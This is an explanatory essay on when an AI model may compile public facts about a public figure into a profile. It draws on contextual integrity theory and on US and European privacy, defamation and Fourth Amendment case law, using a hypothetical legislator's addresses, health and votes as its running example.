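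An assistant that answers users everywhere has to choose which country's norms to apply. The norms of the subject's own country seem the natural place to start, because she took office and her neighbours published things about her under them. But they can't settle the question alone, or a minister in a dictatorship could avoid scrutiny by relying on a custom of never asking how ministers got rich. Here again, evaluating the norms matters more than checking whether the profile follows them, because holding rulers to account is a purpose of politics whether or not the rulers accept it.

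### A recipient without a role

A full description of an information flow includes the recipient's role, but an assistant usually receives only a question from someone it can't identify. A constituent, a reporter and a stalker can ask for Lind's address in the same words, and any of them can claim to be a reporter.

One option is to define the recipient as "anyone who asks", because an assistant that gives a profile to one anonymous user would presumably give it to the next. The test can then be used again to separate the contract profile, which is suitable for anyone, from the movements profile, which isn't. However, this would deny the movements profile to people with good reasons that they can't prove, such as a security adviser whom Lind has hired to find out how exposed she is.

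Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add a sixth parameter to contextual integrity for how the recipient will use the information, and she has become "increasingly persuaded". In theory, this would distinguish the constituent from the stalker. But an assistant would still have to take the user's word for the purpose, so for a dangerous profile the parameter would help mainly where somebody can check the purpose or audit it afterwards.

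### How language model research uses the theory

Computer scientists have used contextual integrity to test and restrain language models. Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu examined nine such works in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) and concluded that all nine depart from the theory. Seven describe flows with all five parameters, but eight define privacy differently from the theory, for example as preventing leaks or obeying the law. All nine use a substitute for norms, usually a statute or people's stated preferences, and none mentions the evaluation.

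Legality and people's preferences can both mislead when used as substitutes for a norm. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Patients may dislike it when doctors report their infections, but the practice serves the purposes of health care. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that a survey of passengers or patients is a reasonable place to start, but that it doesn't establish what the norm is or whether the norm deserves respect.

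The difference can matter a great deal for Lind's profiles. One of the nine works treats information as private if it is irrelevant to the user's task. This is sensible when an assistant fills in a form for its own user, but if the task is to find Lind's house, her address is relevant, so that definition doesn't protect it. A filter for sensitive categories would probably catch the word "Parkinson's" but miss the house, the school and the gym class. American health privacy law wouldn't cover even the diagnosis, because it applies to hospitals and insurers and not to a chatbot that guesses from a list of donors.

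Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that a model's answers about whether a flow is appropriate can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. If a verdict on Lind's address depends on the order of the options, it doesn't come from applying any theory of privacy. None of the nine works accounted for the effects of wording or order.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu set a demanding standard, and research with people often falls short of it too. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, report that studies of human-computer interaction mostly identify which information flows are appropriate and rarely use the full framework to evaluate them. Nissenbaum herself once worked on a survey that used three parameters instead of five to keep the questions readable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept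 that the nine works remain useful and object mainly to the claim that these works measure contextual integrity.

They want academics, officials and industry to deliberate about unfamiliar information flows. Nobody can convene such a group while a user waits for an answer about Lind. A company could hold the discussion in advance for kinds of profile, such as home routines, guessed illnesses and officials' conflicts of interest, and leave the assistant to recognise which kind a request would produce. To do that, the assistant would have to consider the finished combination rather than each fact separately.

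## How much of a public figure's life does the public role open to compilation?

Voters have good reason to know how Lind voted but hardly any reason to know when she goes to the gym, because her votes bear on her public role and her gym class hardly does. This test of role relevance is easy enough to apply to a single fact. But a compiled profile contains many facts, and what they reveal together can be much more or much less relevant than any one of them. An assistant therefore has to apply the test first to each fact and then to what the facts reveal together.

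### When the two tests disagree

Suppose Lind's property record also names the building firm as the seller of the house. Where her family lives is private, and her husband's job normally would be too. Together, the two facts raise the question of whether the firm gave a legislator's family a good price, and the public has a claim to an answer because she voted for the firm's contract. The sale of Cunningham's house also looked like a private transaction until Stern connected the buyer with a defence contractor.

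An assistant that started by discarding facts that seemed irrelevant would keep Lind's absences and votes but drop the directorship that makes one of those votes interesting.

The tests can also conflict in the other direction. Attendance is relevant to a legislator's job, but a long run of absences may suggest an illness. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, was absent for almost four months in 2026. When he returned, he said he had been in treatment for depression, according to Roll Call's *Tom Kean returns to DC after months away and 140 missed votes* (2026). His constituents had a right to know about every vote he missed, but anyone who had inferred a diagnosis from those absences in May would have been guessing.

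*What do lawmakers owe constituents during lengthy absences?* (Dent and Merica, 2026) describes similar cases. Frederica Wilson, an 83-year-old Democrat from Florida, missed weeks of votes while recovering from eye surgery. Kay Granger, a Texas Republican, stopped coming to Congress in the last months of her final term. She turned out to be in an assisted-living facility, and her son said she had "dementia issues". A voting record shows that a member has stopped voting, but not whether the reason is depression, eye surgery or dementia.

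The first test determines which facts a profile can include on their own merits. A fact that fails it can still be included when a relevant combination needs it, but only in as much detail as necessary. The question about the building firm depends on the seller, date and price of Lind's house, so an assistant can raise it without giving the address. Conversely, her absences belong in a list of her votes, but that doesn't justify putting them next to a photograph taken near a clinic.

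The New York Sun's *Congressman Vanished for Four Months* (2026) reports that Kean faced new scrutiny of his record on paid sick leave after he disclosed his depression. His illness is a medical matter, but comparing it with his record lets voters ask whether he supported for other people the kind of leave he needed himself. The comparison is fair partly because Kean announced the illness, and it would have had no basis if an assistant had guessed it.

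### Gertz and the limited public figure

American courts developed a version of role relevance in defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. In 1968 a Chicago policeman shot and killed a young man, whose family hired the lawyer Elmer Gertz to sue the officer. *American Opinion*, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, then called Gertz a "Leninist" and accused him of helping to plan a plot to frame the officer.

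The article was a kind of compiled profile, mixing true details with false ones. Gertz did represent the family, and he had been an officer of the National Lawyers Guild about 15 years earlier. But the magazine made up his membership in a Marxist league and falsely hinted that he had a criminal record. Its managing editor checked none of the charges.

Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials suing for defamation have had to prove that the publisher knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The courts soon extended this rule to public figures, but in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend it to private people. The majority reasoned that public figures can usually reach an audience to correct a lie, and that most of them have accepted closer scrutiny by seeking office or prominence. Quoting an earlier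 case, it said that the public's interest in officials extends to "anything which might touch on an official's fitness for office", including dishonesty and improper motives, even if these also affect the official's private character.

The justices then distinguished two kinds of public figure. A few people are so famous or powerful that they are public figures for all purposes. More often, someone enters or is drawn into a particular controversy and becomes a public figure only for a limited range of issues. Gertz was neither. He had published books and served in civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and he had never discussed the policeman's case with the press. The Court ordered a new trial.

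*Gertz* is about who can sue over a falsehood, so it doesn't determine whether a true profile is fair. One of its two reasons, that public figures can rebut falsehoods, also applies poorly to assistants. Lind can't correct an answer she never sees, and the justices conceded in a footnote that the truth rarely catches up with a lie. Even a quick public correction may not be enough. The New York Times wrongly placed Kai Spears, a college basketball player, in a car involved in a fatal shooting, and corrected the story within days. CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026) reports that a jury awarded him $9.25 million.

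The idea of a limited public figure is useful because it ties relevance to the controversy that made someone known. If an accountant is known for his part in a fraud trial, his work and any payments he took are fair subjects, but his divorce isn't.

The justices preferred to classify people because they didn't trust judges to decide, case by case, "what information is relevant to self-government". Volokh has the same worry about judges deciding what is newsworthy, but judges in Europe took on that task.

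### Princess Caroline's two cases

Caroline von Hannover, the elder daughter of Prince Rainier III of Monaco, spent years trying to stop German magazines from printing photographs of her daily life. German courts treated her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", so outside her home they protected her privacy only in secluded places, and she had to prove each time that she had been in one. She complained that she needed to keep a permanent record of her movements to defend herself from photographers.

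Princess Caroline of Monaco won *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004) at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges held that the decisive question was whether the pictures and articles about her contributed to a debate of general interest. They distinguished reporting on politicians' official conduct from reporting on the private life of someone with no official functions, and concluded that the public had no legitimate interest in knowing where she was.

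Eight years later, in *Von Hannover v. Germany (no. 2)* (2012), she and her husband lost. The table compares the two cases.

| | 2004 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs | Riding, shopping, playing tennis, tripping at a beach club | A walk during a skiing holiday |
| The articles | Her private life | Her father's illness and his children's response to it |
| Her status | A "private" individual without official functions | A public figure, whatever her functions |
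| How photographers worked | Without her consent and amid harassment, once from several hundred metres away | No evidence of secrecy or harassment |
| Result | Germany had failed to protect her | Germany had struck an acceptable balance |

In a 2012 judgment, the European Court of Human Rights listed five criteria: what the publication contributes to a debate of general interest; how well known the person is and what the report is about; how the person behaved beforehand; the content, form and consequences of the publication; and the circumstances in which the pictures were taken. Earlier publication of the same information also counts, but only as one factor among several. On the same day, the Court applied similar criteria in ruling for the publisher of the German newspaper *Bild*, which had reported a television actor's arrest. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the criteria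 in that case also included whether the information was true.

The second case shows how the double test works. The German courts allowed a magazine's picture of a couple walking in St. Moritz, which contributes nothing to public debate by itself, because they judged it together with the article it accompanied. The article was about the reigning prince's failing health and described how his children took turns looking after him while one of them was away skiing. The European judges accepted the German courts' decision. Two similar holiday photographs stayed banned because the magazine had printed them purely for entertainment. One of the accompanying articles mentioned the prince's heart operation, but it was mostly about a ball and the couple's holiday.

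Germany's constitutional court had added that an article contributes nothing to public opinion if it is only a pretext for a picture. Likewise, opening a profile with a sentence about parliamentary attendance wouldn't make a timetable of Lind's week relevant to her office.

The European Court of Human Rights needs strong reasons to overrule national courts that have weighed the criteria properly, and the German courts had changed their approach after 2004. The 2012 ruling therefore doesn't show that the European judges would have allowed the picture themselves.

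In the first case, Judge Ireneu Cabral Barreto agreed that Caroline should win but thought she was plainly a public figure. He proposed measuring public interest in her by how much media coverage she received. By that measure, magazines could make anyone's private life a matter of public interest by writing about it often enough.

### A leader's health

A leader's illness matters to the public mainly because it may affect whether she can do her job, and much of the evidence about that isn't medical. Granger's constituents needed to know that she had stopped attending votes and might not return. They could have learned of her absence from the voting record months before anyone mentioned dementia.

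Wilson's case shows that such a compilation only needs to document the absence. After a reporter, Jamie Dupree, pointed out how long she had been away, she explained that she had had eye surgery. This works less well when an office won't answer. In July 2026, McConnell's office was still saying little about a hospital stay that had begun in mid-June. Jones (2026), in *The missing standard for missing members*, points to the lack of consistent guidelines for how members of Congress disclose long absences. If Congress required an explanation after, say, a month away, outsiders would have less excuse for guessing.

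The public's claim to know about an official's life grows with the power of the office. President François Mitterrand hid his cancer from the public for about a decade, and his former doctor revealed it in a book after his death. The European Court of Human Rights found that France had violated the publisher's freedom of expression, a ruling it later recalled in Caroline's first case. The public interest in the history of Mitterrand's presidency had grown with time, while the need to protect his medical confidentiality had weakened. The ruling supports repeating what is now known about his illness, but not inferring a living president's illness from missed appointments, because an assistant lacks the evidence that Mitterrand's doctor had from treating him for years.

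### Fame that is for sale, brief or over

A celebrity who has sold her wedding photographs to a magazine has little reason to object when an assistant describes the wedding, but she may still have grounds to object if it describes her divorce. A publisher in Caroline's first case argued that her family had always courted attention and was therefore responsible for the public's interest. The 2012 judges rejected the extreme version of this argument, holding that earlier cooperation with the press doesn't deprive someone of all protection. They also noted that the Court had not considered a famous singer's money troubles a matter of general interest.

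How much of a public figure's life is open to compilation depends partly on what the person sold. If a fitness coach sells a diet with pictures of her own weight loss, her customers have a claim to know about her weight-loss surgery, because the pictures mislead anyone who doesn't know about it. They have no similar claim to know about her miscarriage, even if she has talked about her marriage on television.

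People who become famous briefly usually haven't sold anything. The justices in *Gertz* thought that truly involuntary public figures must be "exceedingly rare", but they were writing thirty years before social media. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting in *Berisha v. Lawson* (2021), complained that private citizens can now become public figures overnight. He cited a man whom a Tennessee court treated as a limited public figure partly because he had gone into the jet ski business and advertised in an online newsgroup.

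But popular curiosity alone doesn't give someone a public role. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone*, a 1976 case available on FindLaw, the magazine argued that a sensational divorce was a public controversy. The justices refused to treat every controversy that interests the public as a public controversy in the legal sense. The woman who lost her temper on a train is in a similar position. An assistant can say what happened on the train if news reports have covered it, but knowing her name doesn't entitle the ten million people who watched to her employment history and the street she lives on.

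When someone leaves public life, only some facts about them stay relevant. Gertz had served briefly on the mayor's housing committees several years before the article, and this didn't make him a public official. If Lind retired tomorrow, her vote on the building contract would still matter for as long as people cared about the contract, and historians might want to know more about it than voters did. Her new job might matter too if the building firm had hired her. But after ten years out of public life, her current health and friendships would be no more relevant to her old office than anyone else's.

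### Relatives

The deciding fact in Caroline's first case was that the public was interested in her because of her family, not because of any function of her own. In the second, her father's illness made her holiday relevant. So the parts of a relative's life that bear on the public figure's role can become relevant without making the rest relevant.

Lind's husband chose to be a director of a firm that sought public contracts, so his position and shares in it are open to scrutiny, but his health is not. Her child made no such choice. Still, suppose that Lind has campaigned to abolish private schools and sends the child to one. Voters could reasonably call that hypocrisy, and an assistant could tell them that the school is private, which is the detail that bears on her role, without naming it. The name would help people find the child, which could be dangerous. The man who attacked Judge Salas's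 home, for example, killed her son.

### A home in a residency dispute

The 2004 judgment held that the public had no legitimate interest in knowing where Caroline was, but she didn't represent a district. Many American state legislatures require their members to live in the districts they represent. Suppose Lind is subject to such a rule, and a rival says she really lives in the capital. Where she lives, where her child goes to school and where she takes her weekly gym class are now evidence about whether she can lawfully hold her seat, but the same facts would be useful to a burglar.

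The movements profile in this example passes the second test but is still dangerous. Relevance to the public role gives the public a claim to an answer, but the danger has to be weighed separately. The two conflict less than they seem to here, because the dispute is about where Lind has been living. An account could report that the family's house and the child's school are both outside the district. It doesn't need the address, the name of the school or the time of next Tuesday's class.

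The drawback is that readers would have to trust the account, just as Kratovil's readers could not check where the police chief lived. But an election official or a judge could examine the full evidence privately. If nobody can do that, or if the official is Lind's ally, the case for publishing more is stronger, though readers still would not need to know about the gym.

### Does wide scrutiny catch wrongdoers or drive people away?

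Those who want wide scrutiny argue that powerful people hide misconduct in the parts of life they call private. Cunningham took part of his bribe through the sale of his home. Mitterrand's health looked like a private matter, and his secrecy kept the French from judging whether he was fit to govern. Reporters who confined themselves to speeches and votes would have missed both. Dishonesty in private life can be evidence of dishonesty in office, so the standard in *Gertz*, which covers anything that bears on fitness for office, supports this side.

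The opposing side argues that people will not stand for office if doing so exposes everything about them and their families. Its best evidence is the Brennan Center's finding that abuse makes many local officeholders less willing to run again. Justice Gorsuch worried that the rules on public figures might discourage people of goodwill from taking "even the slightest step toward public life". Justice Thomas, in his own dissent, described how a false rumour linking a pizza restaurant to Democratic politicians led to a shooting that endangered people who happened to be there.

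The Media Law Resource Center's *A Response to Justice Gorsuch* disputes his account of both the facts and the law, and says there is no credible evidence that the protections in *Sullivan* have degraded journalism. The Supreme Court left those protections in place in June 2026, when it again declined to reconsider *Sullivan*, with Thomas and Gorsuch dissenting, as Quinn reported in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*.

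Neither side's evidence is as strong as it looks. The officeholders were describing abuse, which is different from a reporter reading their property records. Gorsuch cited figures showing that trials over media publications had fallen from about 27 a year in the 1980s to three in 2017, but these figures don't count the people who decided against running. The exposures on the other side are a biased sample, because people remember the search that uncovered a bribe but not the ones that found only ordinary details of a marriage.

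It would be better to compare what each broader search adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12 of 600 legislators are hiding misconduct. Comparing everyone's votes with company and property records might expose nine of them. Going through everyone's illnesses, marriages and routines might expose one more, but it would also intrude on 588 people who had done nothing wrong. Someone who thinks this second search would expose all three remaining wrongdoers might reasonably favour it.

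Supporters of wide scrutiny can argue that nobody knows beforehand which private fact will matter, and Cunningham's house is a good example. But this mainly justifies looking at a fact, and the second test still applies before anyone passes it on. An agent that searched every legislator's property records could report only the sales that raised questions.

Voters gain if scrutiny of politicians' finances deters bribe-takers from running for parliament. But scrutiny of their home addresses and children is more likely to deter people who have families to protect, whether or not they are honest.

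## How do courts and legislatures treat compilations of published facts?

Judges in the United States and Europe have held that a compilation can invade someone's privacy even when every part of it is already public. American courts have mostly used this idea to limit what the government may collect or release, while European courts also apply it to private companies. Because a company runs the assistant that compiles Lind's profile, her legal position depends heavily on where she lives.

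### Charles Medico's criminal record

In the late 1970s a CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the "rap sheets" of four brothers named Medico. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, which the FBI collects from police forces around the country. Pennsylvania's crime commission had linked the family's company to organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The journalists wanted only entries that were already public record somewhere. After three of the brothers died, the FBI released their files but still refused to release the rap sheet of the surviving brother, Charles, according to the Reporters Committee, which sued.

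In 1989, the Supreme Court ruled for the government in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Schulz's reference article of the same name explains that the decision brought practical obscurity into the law on public records. The Court also described a "vast difference" between scattered records and a computerised summary. The justices reasoned that the FBI would hardly have spent public money indexing these records if anyone could easily have found them.

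They also took a narrow view of the public interest. The Freedom of Information Act exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and Medico's arrests would have revealed nothing directly about the congressman or about how the Defense Department chose its contractors. It made no difference who was asking or why. *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), published in the winning side's newsletter, called the result "a strikingly broad victory for the Government".

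By this reasoning, Lind's votes would be easy to obtain because they record what an official did. But the test seems too narrow for investigating corruption, because a reporter who suspects a congressman of doing favours needs to know about the person receiving them, just as Stern needed to know who had bought Cunningham's house.

The ruling binds only federal agencies. A newspaper could still have compiled Medico's record by sending someone to every courthouse, and then printed it. Three months later, in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, the Supreme Court overturned a damages award against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a report in a police pressroom. The Court held that when a publisher lawfully obtains a true fact about a matter of public significance, the state may punish publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order". Together, the two rulings let the government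 withhold a compilation of public facts but make it very hard for the government to stop anyone else from publishing one.

### How much tracking makes a mosaic?

In 2005 investigators in Washington attached a GPS tracker to a car driven by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing drugs, and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, but an earlier ruling held that drivers can't expect privacy on public roads. An appeals court nevertheless found that the tracking was a search. It reasoned that strangers might see any one of Jones's trips, but nobody would see a month of them. A visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests she is pregnant.

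In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked its movements. The majority relied on the physical intrusion of attaching the device, but five justices, in separate opinions, accepted that prolonged tracking can invade privacy even in public. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied this idea to phone company records that showed where a robbery suspect's phone had been over seven days.

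Orin Kerr, a law professor, urged courts to reject this approach in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Judges had always examined each step of an investigation separately. If one trip isn't a search and 28 days of trips is, they now have to decide on which day the tracking became a search. Kerr found three different tests in the opinions on Jones's case, none of which identifies that day. Judges could ask whether a stranger would have observed the whole pattern, whether people expect the police to investigate in this way, or whether the government could learn about someone's politics and sex life more or less at will.

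Kerr's other questions are just as hard to answer. If the police track a car for a week and then watch a camera outside the driver's house, should a court add the two together? How long must the police pause before the earlier surveillance no longer counts? Does collecting the data create the mosaic, or does someone also have to analyse it? Four researchers tried to use machine learning to find the threshold, as one of them explains in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), and Kerr criticised their attempt. Even with a precise threshold of this kind, judges would still have to decide whether the Constitution's protection depends on what a computer can learn by a certain day.

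In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court avoided setting a minimum period of location tracking for Fourth Amendment protection. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained two hours of a suspect's location data from Google, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that such a short period reveals little. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". In a footnote, she asked whether officers with a six-hour limit could request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then again from 12:30. This resembles Kerr's question about when the count starts again, but she used it to support protecting short periods too.

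Kerr (2026) had told the justices that Chatrie probably had no claim, because Chatrie had chosen to turn the tracking on. But Kerr also advised them not to rely on how short the period was, and they agreed with him on that point. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, thinks the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it a modest extension of *Carpenter*.

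Stevens & Lee are probably right about phone locations, since courts no longer need to consider them in aggregate. But the approach in *Chatrie* works only for data that deserve protection even as a single item. It could protect Lind's address but not the gym's post, which is harmless until somebody combines it with the address. For facts like that, judges still need some theory of how to treat combinations.

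Counting facts wouldn't help an assistant either. Three facts are enough to reveal when Lind's house is empty, while eighty facts about her career may reveal nothing sensitive. Kerr's problem is also less serious for an assistant than for an officer. An assistant can check a finished profile, but an officer needs to know in advance whether another day of tracking requires a warrant.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it, so an AI company needs no warrant to compile Lind's movements.

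### An old debt and a third of Finland's taxpayers

In 1998 *La Vanguardia*, a Barcelona newspaper, printed two short notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Spain's labour ministry had ordered their publication to attract bidders. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices, although he said the matter had long been settled.

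*Google Spain* (2014) concerned newspaper notices about a man that appeared in Google's results for his name. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in his position can make Google remove such links from the results for their names. The newspaper could keep the notices on its website, and searches for other words could still lead to them. The judges objected to the "structured overview" of a person that a search for a name produces. They observed that without a search engine, people could have connected the information only with great difficulty, if at all. This reasoning is close to practical obscurity, but here it restrained a private company.

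As a rule, the person's rights outweigh both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching the person's name. The judges made an exception for when the person's role in public life gives the public a stronger interest. A search for Lind could therefore still show the contract she voted for, but the exception would do little to justify showing her gym class.

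In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice considered requests for a search engine to remove links to pages about an earlier stage of a criminal case. The search engine may sometimes keep the links, but it must then arrange the results so that the overall picture matches the current legal position, with pages on that position first. If prosecutors had investigated Lind over the contract and cleared her, a fair profile would similarly begin by saying that she was cleared.

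*Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* concerned a much larger compilation, drawn from Finnish tax records. Anyone can inspect these records, and journalists use them every year to report the highest earners' incomes. The tax authority limited how much data it gave journalists electronically, so two related companies paid people to copy records by hand at local offices. In 2002 the companies published the income and wealth of 1.2 million people, about a third of Finland's taxpayers. They later offered a service that let people text a name and receive that person's tax details.

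Finnish authorities banned the mass publication of people's incomes, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found by fifteen votes to two that the ban did not violate freedom of expression. The judges held that the right to private life can still protect facts that are already public, especially when someone collects them and spreads them in a way that people could not have foreseen. They doubted that a list of 1.2 million incomes contributed to public debate, since it mainly let curious readers rank named people who were not public figures. Journalists could still report on particular people's taxes.

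The text-message service is the closest precedent here to an assistant that answers questions about a name. But the ruling only allowed Finland to ban the practice and doesn't require other countries to do the same.

| Ruling | The compilation | Result | Who is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reporters Committee* (1989) | An FBI list of one man's arrests and convictions | The FBI may withhold it | Federal agencies |
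| *Jones*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* (2012–2026) | Records of where a car or phone had been | Collecting them is a search | The government |
| *Google Spain* (2014) | Search results for a name | The person can have some links removed | Search companies |
| *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi and Satamedia* (2017) | Tax details of 1.2 million people | Finland may ban mass publication | Publishers in Finland |

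### Why published facts stay personal in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable living person. It has no general exception for information that is already public. A company that copies the name of Lind's husband from the company register needs a legal basis for using it, such as a legitimate interest that his own interests don't outweigh. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the information accurate, and must use no more of it than its purpose requires.

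Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company can't use it unless an exception applies. One exception covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject", meaning data the person has clearly chosen to publish. A charity published Lind's donation and a photographer published her picture near the clinic, so neither would qualify as health information she chose to publish.

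People who publicly disclose something about themselves still keep some legal protection. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned at a public discussion that he is gay. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that this did not entitle Meta to gather data about his sexual orientation from other sources and analyse them to choose advertisements for him. If Lind told an interviewer that she had Parkinson's disease, an assistant could repeat it but could not treat the interview as permission to compile a record of her clinic visits.

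The stricter rules on sensitive data also cover inferences. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests and published parts of the declarations online. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that the stricter rules apply when a reader could work out sensitive information by comparison or deduction. A donation, some absences and a photograph can therefore become health data when someone compiles them into a profile that suggests an illness.

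The same ruling criticised Lithuania for publishing more about officials' relatives than it needed to fight corruption. Lind's husband could cite it to challenge a profile that described his friends or his finances in general. It would help him much less against a profile that mentioned his position at a firm whose contract his wife had voted for.

Countries must also make exceptions for journalism. The Court of Justice interprets "journalism" broadly, and in 2019 it accepted that a man who filmed police officers and put the video on YouTube might qualify for the exception even though he wasn't a professional journalist. A reporter who asks an assistant about Lind's contract for an article could probably rely on the exception. The company that provides the assistant would have a weaker claim, since *Google Spain* indicated that a search engine's own processing is not journalism.

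The household exemption covers people who use information for purely personal purposes, such as keeping an address book, but not those who publish it to the world. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused to apply the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer whose website described her colleagues and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working part-time. A constituent who reads a profile of Lind at home is therefore probably exempt, but would lose the exemption by posting the profile online.

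The exemption for private use doesn't cover companies that provide the means for it. This limit matters because most people who ask an assistant about someone do so for themselves. Oddly, a stalker who keeps Lind's movements in a private file might argue that data protection law doesn't apply to him, while the company that supplied the profile could not. Laws against stalking would still apply to him.

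### What California leaves out

California has one of the strictest general privacy laws in the United States, but its definition of personal information excludes "publicly available" information. That term covers government records, information that a business reasonably believes the person it describes or widely distributed media have lawfully made public, and information that someone else discloses if the person hadn't restricted it to a particular audience. The definition also excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public concern.

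Lind's votes and absences, her husband's directorship and the property record would fall outside the law, and the gym's post probably would too. She could argue that the school newsletter was only for parents, but that argument would be weaker if the school had posted the newsletter on an open website.

The definition applies to information fact by fact, so it gives no obvious basis for treating a combination of exempt facts as more private than its parts. Inferences may be an exception. In 2022, California's attorney general issued an opinion that a business must show people the inferences it uses to profile them, even those drawn from public records. Under that opinion, which courts don't have to follow, the guess about Lind's illness could be personal information even though none of the facts behind it were.

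Lind's rights would still be limited. Californians can ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information, but they can have it deleted only if the business collected it from them, and Lind gave the AI company nothing. Since 2025 the law has made explicit that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it, but this doesn't change which public facts the definition of personal information excludes.

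California's approach avoids much of Volokh's objection that privacy laws let the government stop people from repeating true facts, but as a result it mostly doesn't address the effects of combining those facts.

### Laws that hide home addresses

After the attack on Judge Salas's family, Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act of 2022, which restricts the sale and publication of particular facts about federal judges and their close relatives. Data brokers may not knowingly sell their home addresses and certain other details, including information about their children. Other businesses must take such details down within 72 hours of a written request. The Act exempts news and other speech on matters of public concern.

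New Jersey's Daniel's Law protects current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, and relatives who live with them. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, explains in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025) that a protected person can tell a business to stop disclosing a home address or unlisted phone number. A business that is still disclosing it after ten working days owes at least $1,000 for each violation. Listing the information in a database counts as disclosure even if nobody searches for it.

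Atlas Data Privacy sends these notices for its subscribers and sues businesses that ignore them. About 19,000 people have assigned it their claims, so a broker that listed all of them and ignored their notices could owe at least $19 million. Dozens of companies responded that the law violates the First Amendment. They accept that protecting officials is a compelling aim, but argue that the law singles out speech by its content and makes them pay even when they are not at fault.

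The case has gone on for two years over whether Daniel's Law requires proof of fault. A federal trial judge upheld the law in 2024 after interpreting it to require negligence, because he thought liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional. The Third Circuit was unsure this interpretation was right, so it asked the New Jersey Supreme Court. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026), that court answered in August that a business can owe damages without any guilty state of mind. The New Jersey Globe's *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault* cites as key evidence that lawmakers removed language resembling a negligence standard in 2022.

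The New Jersey justices left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit. First Amendment experts told Law360 that the justices' answer had probably doomed Daniel's Law (*NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*). In mid-September the Third Circuit was still considering the challenge, and it refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the meantime (Law360, *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*).

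Courts have struck down West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law, which also covered public defenders and allowed lawsuits over disclosures that a reasonable person would expect to expose someone to harassment or harm (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses*, 2025). A trial judge found it unconstitutional because officials could sue without first asking for the information to be removed and without showing that the publisher knew it was doing anything wrong (Troutman, *West Virginia's Daniel's Law Held Facially Unconstitutional*, 2025). A different federal appeals court agreed in October 2026 (Smalley, *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, 2026).

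New Jersey's law has a better chance in court because it gives businesses a warning. A broker that is still selling a judge's address ten working days after she asks it to stop can hardly claim ignorance. But the state supreme court refused to treat the notice as a substitute for fault, and the Third Circuit had worried that ten days might be so short that businesses would remove lawful information to be safe. Still, the law survived Kratovil's challenge over the police chief's address, and in April 2026 a federal judge upheld it as applied to a political fundraising firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

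Outside groups disagree about these laws. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026), objected that West Virginia's law had no exception for news and so could suppress reporting that holds officials to account. The privacy group EPIC (2025) asked the Third Circuit to uphold New Jersey's law and to recognise that not all data protection laws are unconstitutional. Adding the federal Act's exception for news would address much of the Reporters Committee's objection and still let a judge's family have their address removed from a broker's site.

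These laws name the protected facts, which avoids Kerr's problem of deciding when a mosaic begins. But they can fail to cover a dangerous combination of unlisted facts. New Jersey's law might not apply to a profile that left out a judge's street address but described her house, her church and the hour of the service. Legislators like Lind are also not on the federal or New Jersey list of protected people.

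An AI company that received a New Jersey judge's notice would have to keep her address out of every answer. Deleting it from one database would not be enough if the assistant could find it again on the web. Since the company could owe $1,000 for revealing the address by accident, it might block all questions about where she lives, including one from a reporter checking whether she meets a residency rule.

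### Who would answer for a profile of Lind?

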